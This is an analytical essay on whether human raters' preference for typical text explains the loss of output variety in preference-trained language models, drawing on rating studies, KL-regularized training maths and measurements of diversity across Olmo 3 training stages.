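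Participants' written comments suggest that at least some of them wanted the longer answers they rewarded. In these comments, 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while only 7% asked for shorter ones. Both percentages are probably too low, because the software used to detect these requests missed most of the indirect ones. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ones. The median answer had just 57 words, so many people may have had good reason to want more.

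People may likewise want typical text without thinking to mention it. Participants' stated priorities offer some support for this. On average, they rated the importance of creativity at 70 out of 100, compared with 87 for fluency, 89 for factuality and 90 for helpfulness. People with these priorities might well choose a clear, expected answer over an inventive one. However, these ratings were about AI models in general, and someone who asks for a poem may care much more about creativity than she said in a survey.

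### Raters and the people who asked

PRISM participants judged answers to their own prompts, but hired raters usually judge answers to prompts someone else wrote. Suppose a physics teacher asks why the sky is blue. Her pupils already know about Rayleigh scattering, and she wants a fresh way to explain it. The answer about other people's sunsets would suit her, but a rater who sees only the question would probably choose the textbook answer, because it suits most people who ask.

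A sensible guess about the typical user can greatly exaggerate what users want as a group. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask this question would prefer the textbook answer and 40% the one about sunsets. Raters who try to serve the most likely user might pick the textbook answer 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

gap from users' own choices = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

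gap from raters' choices = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

The reward model would learn a gap more than five times too large. This would happen even if no rater liked familiar text, as long as raters knew that most people want the usual answer and didn't know who was asking.

The memory experiment gives some evidence that outsiders are poor at guessing what a user wants. A language model judge was given the question, both answers and notes about the user, but predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Human raters might do better, though they would rarely have such notes.

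The same experiment gives some evidence against the view that users want less conventional answers than raters do. Users compared answers that drew on their personal details with general answers that did not. When the model had ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the general one in 41.9%. When it was told to personalise as much as possible, they still preferred the general answer, by 49.3% to 34.6%. The automatic judges chose personalised answers more often than users did. A general answer isn't necessarily typical in its wording, but these users showed no overall preference for personalised answers.

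In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of repeated human judgments on open-ended requests. They took 50 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as for slogans and stories, and chose 15 distinct answers to each. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare the answers in each of 500 pairs, which gave another 12,500 judgments. In total, 2,296 crowdworkers took part.

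Their instructions had both gaps described so far. Raters had to judge how well an answer served "the user's goal", although the request came from a stranger and was at most a couple of sentences long. The instructions also invited raters to follow their intuition if they were unsure.

Jiang and colleagues compared each answer's average rating with its probability under 56 language models. The correlation was 0.36. On these requests, systems built to judge quality tracked human ratings about as well, with correlations of 0.33 for six reward models and 0.31 for four versions of AI judges. In the paired comparisons, the gap in probability between two answers correlated with the strength of raters' preference at 0.31 to 0.46, depending on the language model.

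This extends the link between probability and preference to the open-ended tasks that worry Zhang and colleagues most. It doesn't show bias, because the researchers had no separate measure of quality and the more probable answers may have been better. Most of the 56 models had also gone through post-training, so they would assign high probability to text in a chatbot's style, and the correlation doesn't measure typicality under a base model.

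The link weakened where raters disagreed. Among the 90 answers with the most widely spread ratings, the correlation with probability fell to 0.05, while it stayed at 0.23 for the reward models and 0.25 for the AI judges. If undecided raters had been falling back on predictable wording, probability should still have predicted their average rating. But raters may have disagreed on these answers because they had firm, opposing tastes, not because they had no opinion. The result also depends on how one measures disagreement, since another method left the correlation at 0.32.

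Chatbot arenas avoid the gap between rater and user, because voters write their own prompts. An earlier release of the French arena's votes showed no separate preference for predictable text, whereas HelpSteer's contractors, who judged responses to prompts they hadn't written for their own use, did favour typical responses. We would expect this difference if raters overvalued familiar text because they didn't know what the user wanted. But the HelpSteer estimate doesn't control for length, and the two datasets differ in language, models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

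### Users are short of time too

A defender of raters can reply that users rarely give an answer their full attention either. Someone who asks for a quick email wants to read it once and send it. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people described how they decide whether an email is worth drafting. They mentioned urgency in 66% of their answers and the effort or time AI would save in 32%. For people like these, a draft they can understand in one reading is more useful than an equally good one that needs two. A rater who chooses quickly may represent them better than one who spends half an hour comparing drafts.

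This is a good argument for counting ease of reading as part of quality. It works best when users can tell immediately whether an answer is good, as with a joke or a short email. It gives much less support to quick judgments of accuracy. For example, the simulated shopping assistant's customers were satisfied with answers that led them to bad purchases. Busy users want answers that are both easy to read and correct, but a hurried rater can reliably judge only how easy they are to read.

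Users and raters may also find different things easy to read. A nurse can read a sentence of medical shorthand faster than the plain version, while a hired rater would probably find the plain version easier. The two would then choose different versions, even though they are under similar time pressure.

### The same answer many times

Even a user's own careful choice between two responses can be a poor guide to which one a model should keep giving. Suppose a person enjoys the joke about the mugged coffee at 7 out of 10 the first time she hears it, but only at 2 each time after that. She enjoys the gap-year joke and many others at 6. A rater who compares the mugging joke with any of the others for the first time is right to pick it. But over five mornings, repeating it gives her 7 + 4 × 2 = 15 points, while five different jokes rated 6 give her 30. The best plan is to tell the mugging joke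 once and then four others, for a total of 31.

A model that can't remember what it told her yesterday can't follow that plan. The best it can do is tell the mugging joke some fraction q of the time and otherwise tell a joke she hasn't heard. For two mornings, her expected enjoyment is:

total = 12 + 2q − 5q²

The 2q is the mugging joke's one-point advantage on each morning. The 5q² is the five-point loss if she gets it twice, multiplied by the probability of that happening, q². The total is highest at q = 0.2, where she gets 12.2 points. Always telling the mugging joke gives her 9 points, and never telling it gives her 12. Over five mornings, the best value of q falls to about 5%. So a joke that beats every other joke in one-to-one comparisons should rarely be told to a regular user.

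How much a user values a joke today depends on the one they got yesterday. Collecting more ratings can't capture this, because the reward model scores only a prompt and a response, and yesterday's joke is in neither. Raters could take it into account if the prompt included the user's earlier conversations, but that would only help an assistant that remembers its users.

Giving the same answer to many users with different tastes raises a separate problem. If each user hears a joke only once and doesn't repeat it to others, the mugging joke is still the best choice for everyone who shares the rater's taste. Varying the joke at random can even please fewer users. Suppose that 60% of users prefer the mugging joke and 40% the gap-year joke. Always telling the mugging joke pleases 60%, whereas choosing at random in the same proportions gives users the joke they prefer only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4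 = 52% of the time. Offering both jokes would please everyone.

A conventional response can be less useful when its audience has already seen it from other users. If ten colleagues each ask for a joke to open a meeting, only the first to tell the mugging joke will get much of a laugh. Recruiters like every cover letter to name the position near the top, but a hundred letters with the same opening sentence don't help them choose a candidate.

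Such overlaps are common for some requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. Two people given random responses from that pool would both get a river about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and without a sample of human answers, nobody knows how often people would write the same thing. Still, a rater who sees one river metaphor can't know that the next user will probably get one too.

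Repetition can help users. Someone who asks for a status report every Friday is better off if the layout never changes, and someone who converts recipe measurements wants the same answer each time. In these cases, single comparisons may undervalue the familiar format, because a rater who sees it once doesn't benefit from knowing where to look. The fact that users see many responses over time, while raters judge a single comparison, is therefore a much stronger reason for variety in jokes and stories than in routine work.

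Choices between two responses can miss changes in how satisfied people are with both. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times, points out that a delay affecting both answers can't change which one wins a vote, although it may stop the user from asking another question. Votes also wouldn't show boredom with a style that both answers share.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows that such a divergence can be large. It analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner stayed flat, so a developer who kept only those votes would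 not have seen that people were becoming harder to please.

The researchers attribute the trend to standards that rose as better models appeared. New voters in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote, which boredom with the site's answers wouldn't easily explain, so the study is not evidence that people tire of conventional text. A developer could test whether they do by showing raters five answers from each of two models, as a regular user might see them over a week, and asking which model they would rather keep using. If the model with the more typical answers won most comparisons of single answers but lost this one, its ratings had overstated its value to regular users.

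## Whether the loss of variety shows that ratings were biased

Post-trained models repeat themselves more than the base models they come from, for example by repeating the same coffee joke. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text. The repetition is further evidence that raters are biased only if a model trained on unbiased ratings would have kept more of its variety.

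### From a typicality term to a narrower model

In preference training, the developer tries to raise the average reward while penalizing movement away from the original model. The penalty is β times the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to response y. A large β keeps the two models close.

When the balance is as good as it can be, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. Reward minus penalty must then come to the same value, c, for every response:

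r(y) − β × [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] = c

Zhang and colleagues replace r(y) with their sum of true utility and credit for typicality, r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y). Solving for log π(y) gives

log π(y) = (1 + α/β) × log π_ref(y) + r_true(y)/β − c/β

and taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is positive, the exponent on the base model's probability is greater than 1, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer.

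Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true utility is equal, so it cancels out. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker in cases like this.

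Zhang and colleagues' α of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, so it has to be divided by the number of tokens before it goes into the formula. The table shows how much this conversion changes the size of the effect if each joke is 100 tokens long and β is 0.1.

| Value of α | Exponent | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Chance that two users get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
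| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 0.57, without conversion | 6.7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 93% |
| 0.0057, after conversion | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 39% |

After conversion, the typicality term barely changes which joke the model produces. A smaller β would magnify the term's effect. At a β of 0.001, on the same reward scale, even the converted α gives an exponent of 6.7.

But a small β magnifies differences in quality just as much. The first joke's log-probability is 0.92 nats higher than the third's, which earns it about 0.005 points of extra reward (0.0057 × 0.92). If the third joke is better by more than that, the difference in quality outweighs the credit for typicality at any β. Zhang and colleagues note that their argument needs only approximately equal quality, but for it to hold here, the jokes could differ in quality by only a few thousandths of a point.

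The term affects wording much more. Two 100-token responses that differ by 0.62 nats per token, the typical gap between equally correct HelpSteer responses, differ by 62 nats overall. The more typical one gets about 0.35 extra points, which at a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 34. A bias of the estimated size could therefore push a model strongly towards predictable phrasing while having little effect on its choice among a few common ideas.

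Very short answers are an exception, because the average and the total are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking a trained model to name a US state. It keeps answering California or Texas, although every state is equally correct. If the α from HelpSteer applied to answers of one or two tokens, it could easily explain this. But HelpSteer's responses are far longer, and raters probably see few pairs where the whole response is a state's name.

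The derivation also assumes that the same model defines typicality and serves as the reference for the penalty. In practice, the reference is usually the model as it stood after training on example answers. That model may already favour California, in which case the penalty preserves this tendency whatever raters think.

### Narrowing without biased raters

If α is zero, raters give no credit for typicality. Suppose the base model tells two jokes equally often, and one is truly better by 0.2 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters pick the better joke only 55% of the time. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies its odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the trained model tells it 88% of the time, even though the raters' preference was slight and accurate.

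The same thing can happen with the three jokes. If the third is 0.2 points better than the other two, the trained model tells them with probabilities of about 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. Two users then get the same joke 49% of the time, almost exactly as often as when α equalled β and all three were equally good. Someone who measured only the loss of variety couldn't tell a bias towards typical jokes from an accurate preference for a rare one.

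GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that developers' usual settings make this kind of collapse the correct solution to the training problem. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a 0.1 difference in reward makes the better of two otherwise equal responses about 10⁴³ times as likely. Better data or more computing power would not help, because even a perfectly trained model would collapse.

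Random error in the reward model could have the same effect. With a limited number of ratings, two equally good jokes will rarely get exactly the same score. At a β of 0.001, a chance difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring joke by exp(10), or about 22,000. The language model would settle on one joke because of noise, even if the raters had no systematic bias.

One of their results supports Zhang and colleagues. If two responses have exactly the same reward, training keeps their relative odds the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. So with unbiased raters and a perfect reward model, the three equally good jokes would keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any further narrowing would need another cause, such as raters giving credit for typicality.

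However, the same result means that unbiased ratings can't make a rare joke as common as its equals. GX-Chen and colleagues propose doing this by adding a bonus to the reward of each good but rare response:

bonus for y = β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Here z is a good response that the base model often gives. With a β of 0.1, the second joke gets a bonus of 0.05 and the third a bonus of 0.09, and the model tells each joke a third of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, this amounts to setting α to −β among good responses, which makes the exponent zero. An even spread would therefore require rewards that favour untypical responses, and a model without an even spread may have learned from neutral raters.

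When a rarer response is also the better one, the penalty strength β determines which response the trained model favours. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the worse response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, while the better one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The trained model is equally likely to produce either response when β is (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.13. Above that value, it favours the more familiar response despite its lower reward. A model can therefore be too conventional because its developer chose a strong penalty.

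Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already shown that the penalty can override accurate ratings. They assume that a trained model should give competing answers in the proportions that raters prefer them. Without a penalty, if 51% of raters preferred one response, the model would give only that response. With the usual penalty, the trained model matches raters' proportions if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the base model favored the answers equally, which base models almost never do.

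One of their prompts asks for a drink suggestion, with coffee and tea as the possible answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer tea, but the base model suggests coffee 80% of the time. At a β of 1, the trained model's probability of suggesting tea is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

If the base model had suggested coffee 99% of the time, tea would fall to 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. In tests on two models, the base model's odds between two randomly paired responses were usually very lopsided, while the reward model's were more even. They suspect that the lopsided odds are partly due to differences in response length.

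Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. The pure version gave the smaller model a perplexity of about 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training, and the text did not read naturally. They therefore had to restrict the bonus to responses that were reasonably probable under the base model. The revised method brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to raters' preferences by their measure. The failure of the pure version is some evidence for the defenders of typicality, because a method that ignored typicality produced a great deal of nonsense.

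Matching raters' proportions is also a debatable goal, since always suggesting tea would please more one-time users. Either way, Xiao and colleagues' result shows that training can distort accurate ratings.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards collapse, and describes the penalty as only counteracting that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the reward shrinks as the outcome becomes more common. A model choosing between two jokes with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 would then eventually tell them about 55% and 45% of the time. Neither the problem nor the fix depends on where the rewards come from.

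Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these other causes. They write that typicality bias "exacerbates the algorithmic causes of mode collapse", and they list training on example answers and rigid chat formats among the causes of lost variety. The disagreement is about how much of the loss is due to raters once the other causes are accounted for.

### Narrowing before any preference training

Training on example answers comes before preference training, so any variety lost in the earlier stage can't be a direct result of choices between paired answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss after each stage for Olmo 3, a later generation of one of the model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied. Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage, which let Karouzos and colleagues compare 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter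 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged the distance between pairs of answers. A score of 0 means that the software detected no difference in meaning among the 16 answers. The base model averaged 0.32 across the tasks, and the two finished assistants averaged 0.12 and 0.11.

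The assistants, Think and Instruct, went through the same three kinds of training with different data. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning without training on example answers or preference pairs. Their rewards were mostly for maths, code or following instructions. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

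| Model | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety happened during training on example answers. These came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the size of the loss to this narrow range of sources. Instruct started from the version of Think produced by this training, and then trained on answers from a wider range of models. Its variety rose from 38% to 62% of the base model's, so training on example answers can restore variety as well as remove it.

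Training on preference pairs reduced Instruct's variety by a further 23 points, which is compatible with the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour. But on grade-school maths problems, the same stage increased its variety by 21 points. The pairs also seem to have come mostly from models. Some set a stronger model's response against a weaker one's, and a GPT model had judged others. Human raters had at most an indirect part in the severe narrowing, though their taste could have entered through the models that wrote and judged the responses, which had probably learned from human ratings.

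RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because training had changed those models little on these tasks and one would expect them to keep most of their variety. They got between 50% and 61% of the grade-school maths problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. The result still shows that reinforcement learning needn't cause a collapse in variety within an ordinary training run, even if the theory predicts one eventually.

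*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports the view that the example answers matter most at this stage. It measures how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, divided by how often two people's answers match. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small assistants started with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their answers matched more often than people's. After enough training on real people's survey answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers and others less. Training moved both groups towards the human level.

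A developer who collected example answers from thousands of people would therefore have less reason to expect a collapse in variety than one who took them from two models. But choosing examples also involves judging quality. If the people who write or select the examples prefer conventional answers, they can overvalue familiarity before anyone compares pairs of answers.

### How much of the lost variety was poor work

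When a base model answers a question with an unrelated list of links, the answer adds to the measured variety, but few users would miss it. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) made an early attempt to separate useful variety from this kind of failure. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, on 484 open-ended questions.

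On the larger of Lake and colleagues' two sets of questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after post-training. The average answer grew from 37 words to 412, and the helpfulness score GPT-4 gave rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5. They then looked for content in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's. Base model answers with a lot of such content tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly made points that the chat model also made.

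Many of the chat model's answers combined views that the base model gave in separate answers. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually answered yes on some attempts and no on others, whereas the chat model usually presented both sides every time. One chat answer might therefore show a reader more of the debate than one base-model answer, even though the chat answers were more alike.

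This explanation doesn't apply to jokes, because a model asked for one joke can't combine the gap-year joke with the mugging joke. Long answers also share more common words just because they are long, so part of the apparent loss of variety may come from the measure. And GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage, so if it favored chatbot-style answers, it may have underrated the usefulness of the ideas lost from the base model.

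*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* builds quality into the measure of variety. For each of 108 open-ended programming tasks, the researchers ran the generated programs on test inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result every time, and two valid programs counted as different if any of their results differed. For 100 story prompts, where no such test exists, a GPT model scored quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and each pair of stories received

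effective variety = (quality of A) × (quality of B) × (1 − similarity)

Two stories with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3 score 0.18. Two with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32, even though they are much more alike. On measures like this, preference-trained models produced more varied programs and stories than base models did.

This is the right thing to count for a developer who needs many usable programs. It is less useful for deciding whether raters are biased, because a rise in quality can hide a loss of variety among good responses, and the programming results contained such a loss. The story scores have a further problem. A judge that overvalues familiar writing would score conventional stories too highly and so report more effective variety than readers would find.

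Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate real narrowing from the removal of mistakes. They measured variety among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. For example, if variety falls by 0.20 overall and by 0.15 among correct answers, they count three quarters of the loss as real narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of mistakes.

| Task | Share of the loss that was narrowing among correct answers |
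|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions about format) | 83.4% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | Under 10% |

The figure for MBPP may be too low. According to Karouzos and colleagues' published averages for each model, Think's variety on MBPP fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all programs and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. The fall among correct programs was therefore about 65% as large as the fall among all programs (0.132 against 0.202). The share for Instruct is 62%. Correct solutions to MBPP problems also became much more alike in structure, with an average distance of 0.93 for the base model and 0.59 for Think.

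The low figure for HumanEval has a different weakness. The base model solved only 1.6% of those problems on an average attempt, so its correct programs must have come from a small number of problems, presumably easy ones with few sensible solutions. Think solved nearly all the problems, which makes the two sets of correct programs hard to compare. Post-training still overwhelmingly removed failures, since the share of problems with at least one correct program in 16 attempts rose from 14% to 96%.

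IFEval counts a response as correct if it follows rules about format, such as a limit on length, even if it is dull, inaccurate or makes no sense. Some of the 83.4% may therefore be the loss of poor answers that happened to follow the rules, and a stricter criterion would probably give a lower figure.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, post-training removed some correct answers. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think. Think's variety fell by 79% on this task, and taking its most frequent answer gave worse results than taking its first. When a model keeps repeating a common misconception, asking again is less likely to produce a correct answer.

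Extra variety can also be a sign of worse work. The researchers concluded that making Think answer without writing out its reasoning did not restore variety. This held on most tasks, but variety in summaries of Reddit posts doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32, while the share of summaries that a GPT model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%.

### Better stories that resemble each other

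The contrast between quality and variety was sharpest for stories. Both finished assistants lost 63% of the base model's variety on creative writing prompts. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with 2.6 for 16 stories from either assistant. Yet the assistants' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time.

GPT-4.1 mini made those judgments, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its scores as background rather than primary evidence. The model may have favoured the style of other chatbots, but that bias would have to be very large to produce 97% by itself. Base models also often fail to write a proper story on request. Most readers would probably agree that the assistants' stories were better on average.

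That doesn't mean the loss of variety was necessary. For Instruct, the gains and losses came at different rates:

| Stage of Instruct | Variety among stories | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | |
| After example answers | 0.276 | 93.1% |
| After preference pairs | 0.225 | 96.9% |
| Finished model | 0.202 | 97.3% |

After training on example answers, Instruct's stories already won 93.1% of comparisons. The later stages removed about another quarter of the remaining variety and added 4.2 points to the win rate. Because the win rate can't exceed 100%, it may understate the improvement. Comparing the finished model's stories directly with those from the example-answer stage would show how much better the later ones were. If readers saw little difference, the improvement would not have been worth the lost variety, at least for regular users who ask for many stories.

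The comparison with the base model also can't show whether raters would overvalue a typical story when both stories are competent. A rater with no preference for familiar stories would still choose an ordinary, complete story over an original one that becomes incoherent halfway through. Training on that rater's choices would raise quality and lower variety, as happened here.

### Telling the causes apart

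A bias towards typical text should leave a particular pattern. It favours responses that were already common, whereas an accurate preference for quality can favour a rare one. For any two responses, the formula at the start of this section gives

log-odds after training = (1 + α/β) × (log-odds before) + (difference in true utility)/β

The names of US states make a good test because no state is a better answer than another. Suppose a model names California three times as often as Ohio before preference training. If raters give typicality no credit, the ratio should still be about 3 afterwards. If α equals β, it should be 9. A researcher could plot the log-odds after training against the log-odds before it for many pairs of states and see whether the slope is greater than 1. The "before" model should already have been trained on example answers, so that the slope excludes their effect. Jokes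 would be less suitable because the most common joke may also be the funniest, so a steep slope could reflect quality.

Karouzos and colleagues' results do not closely match the pattern that typicality bias predicts. Typicality depends mostly on wording, so if raters rewarded predictable wording, the wording of responses should narrow more than their ideas. In Olmo 3, meanings converged, while variety in vocabulary and phrasing stayed about the same or increased. For Think's stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of that rise may come from the base model repeating phrases within a story, which would lower its score, so the comparison doesn't rule out a bias towards predictable wording. But it suggests that something else caused most of the narrowing in these models, such as learning the same few plots from the same two teachers.

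To test this directly, researchers could take a model trained only on example answers and train two copies of it with the same β. The first copy would use an ordinary reward model built from human ratings. The second would use the same reward model, but the researchers would subtract the estimated credit for typicality from each reward. New readers would then judge the quality of both copies' responses, and the researchers would measure variety among responses that readers rated equally good. If the second copy is more varied and its responses are no worse, the credit for typicality was too large and reduced the first copy's variety. If the second copy is more varied but readers like its responses less, at least part of that credit was deserved.
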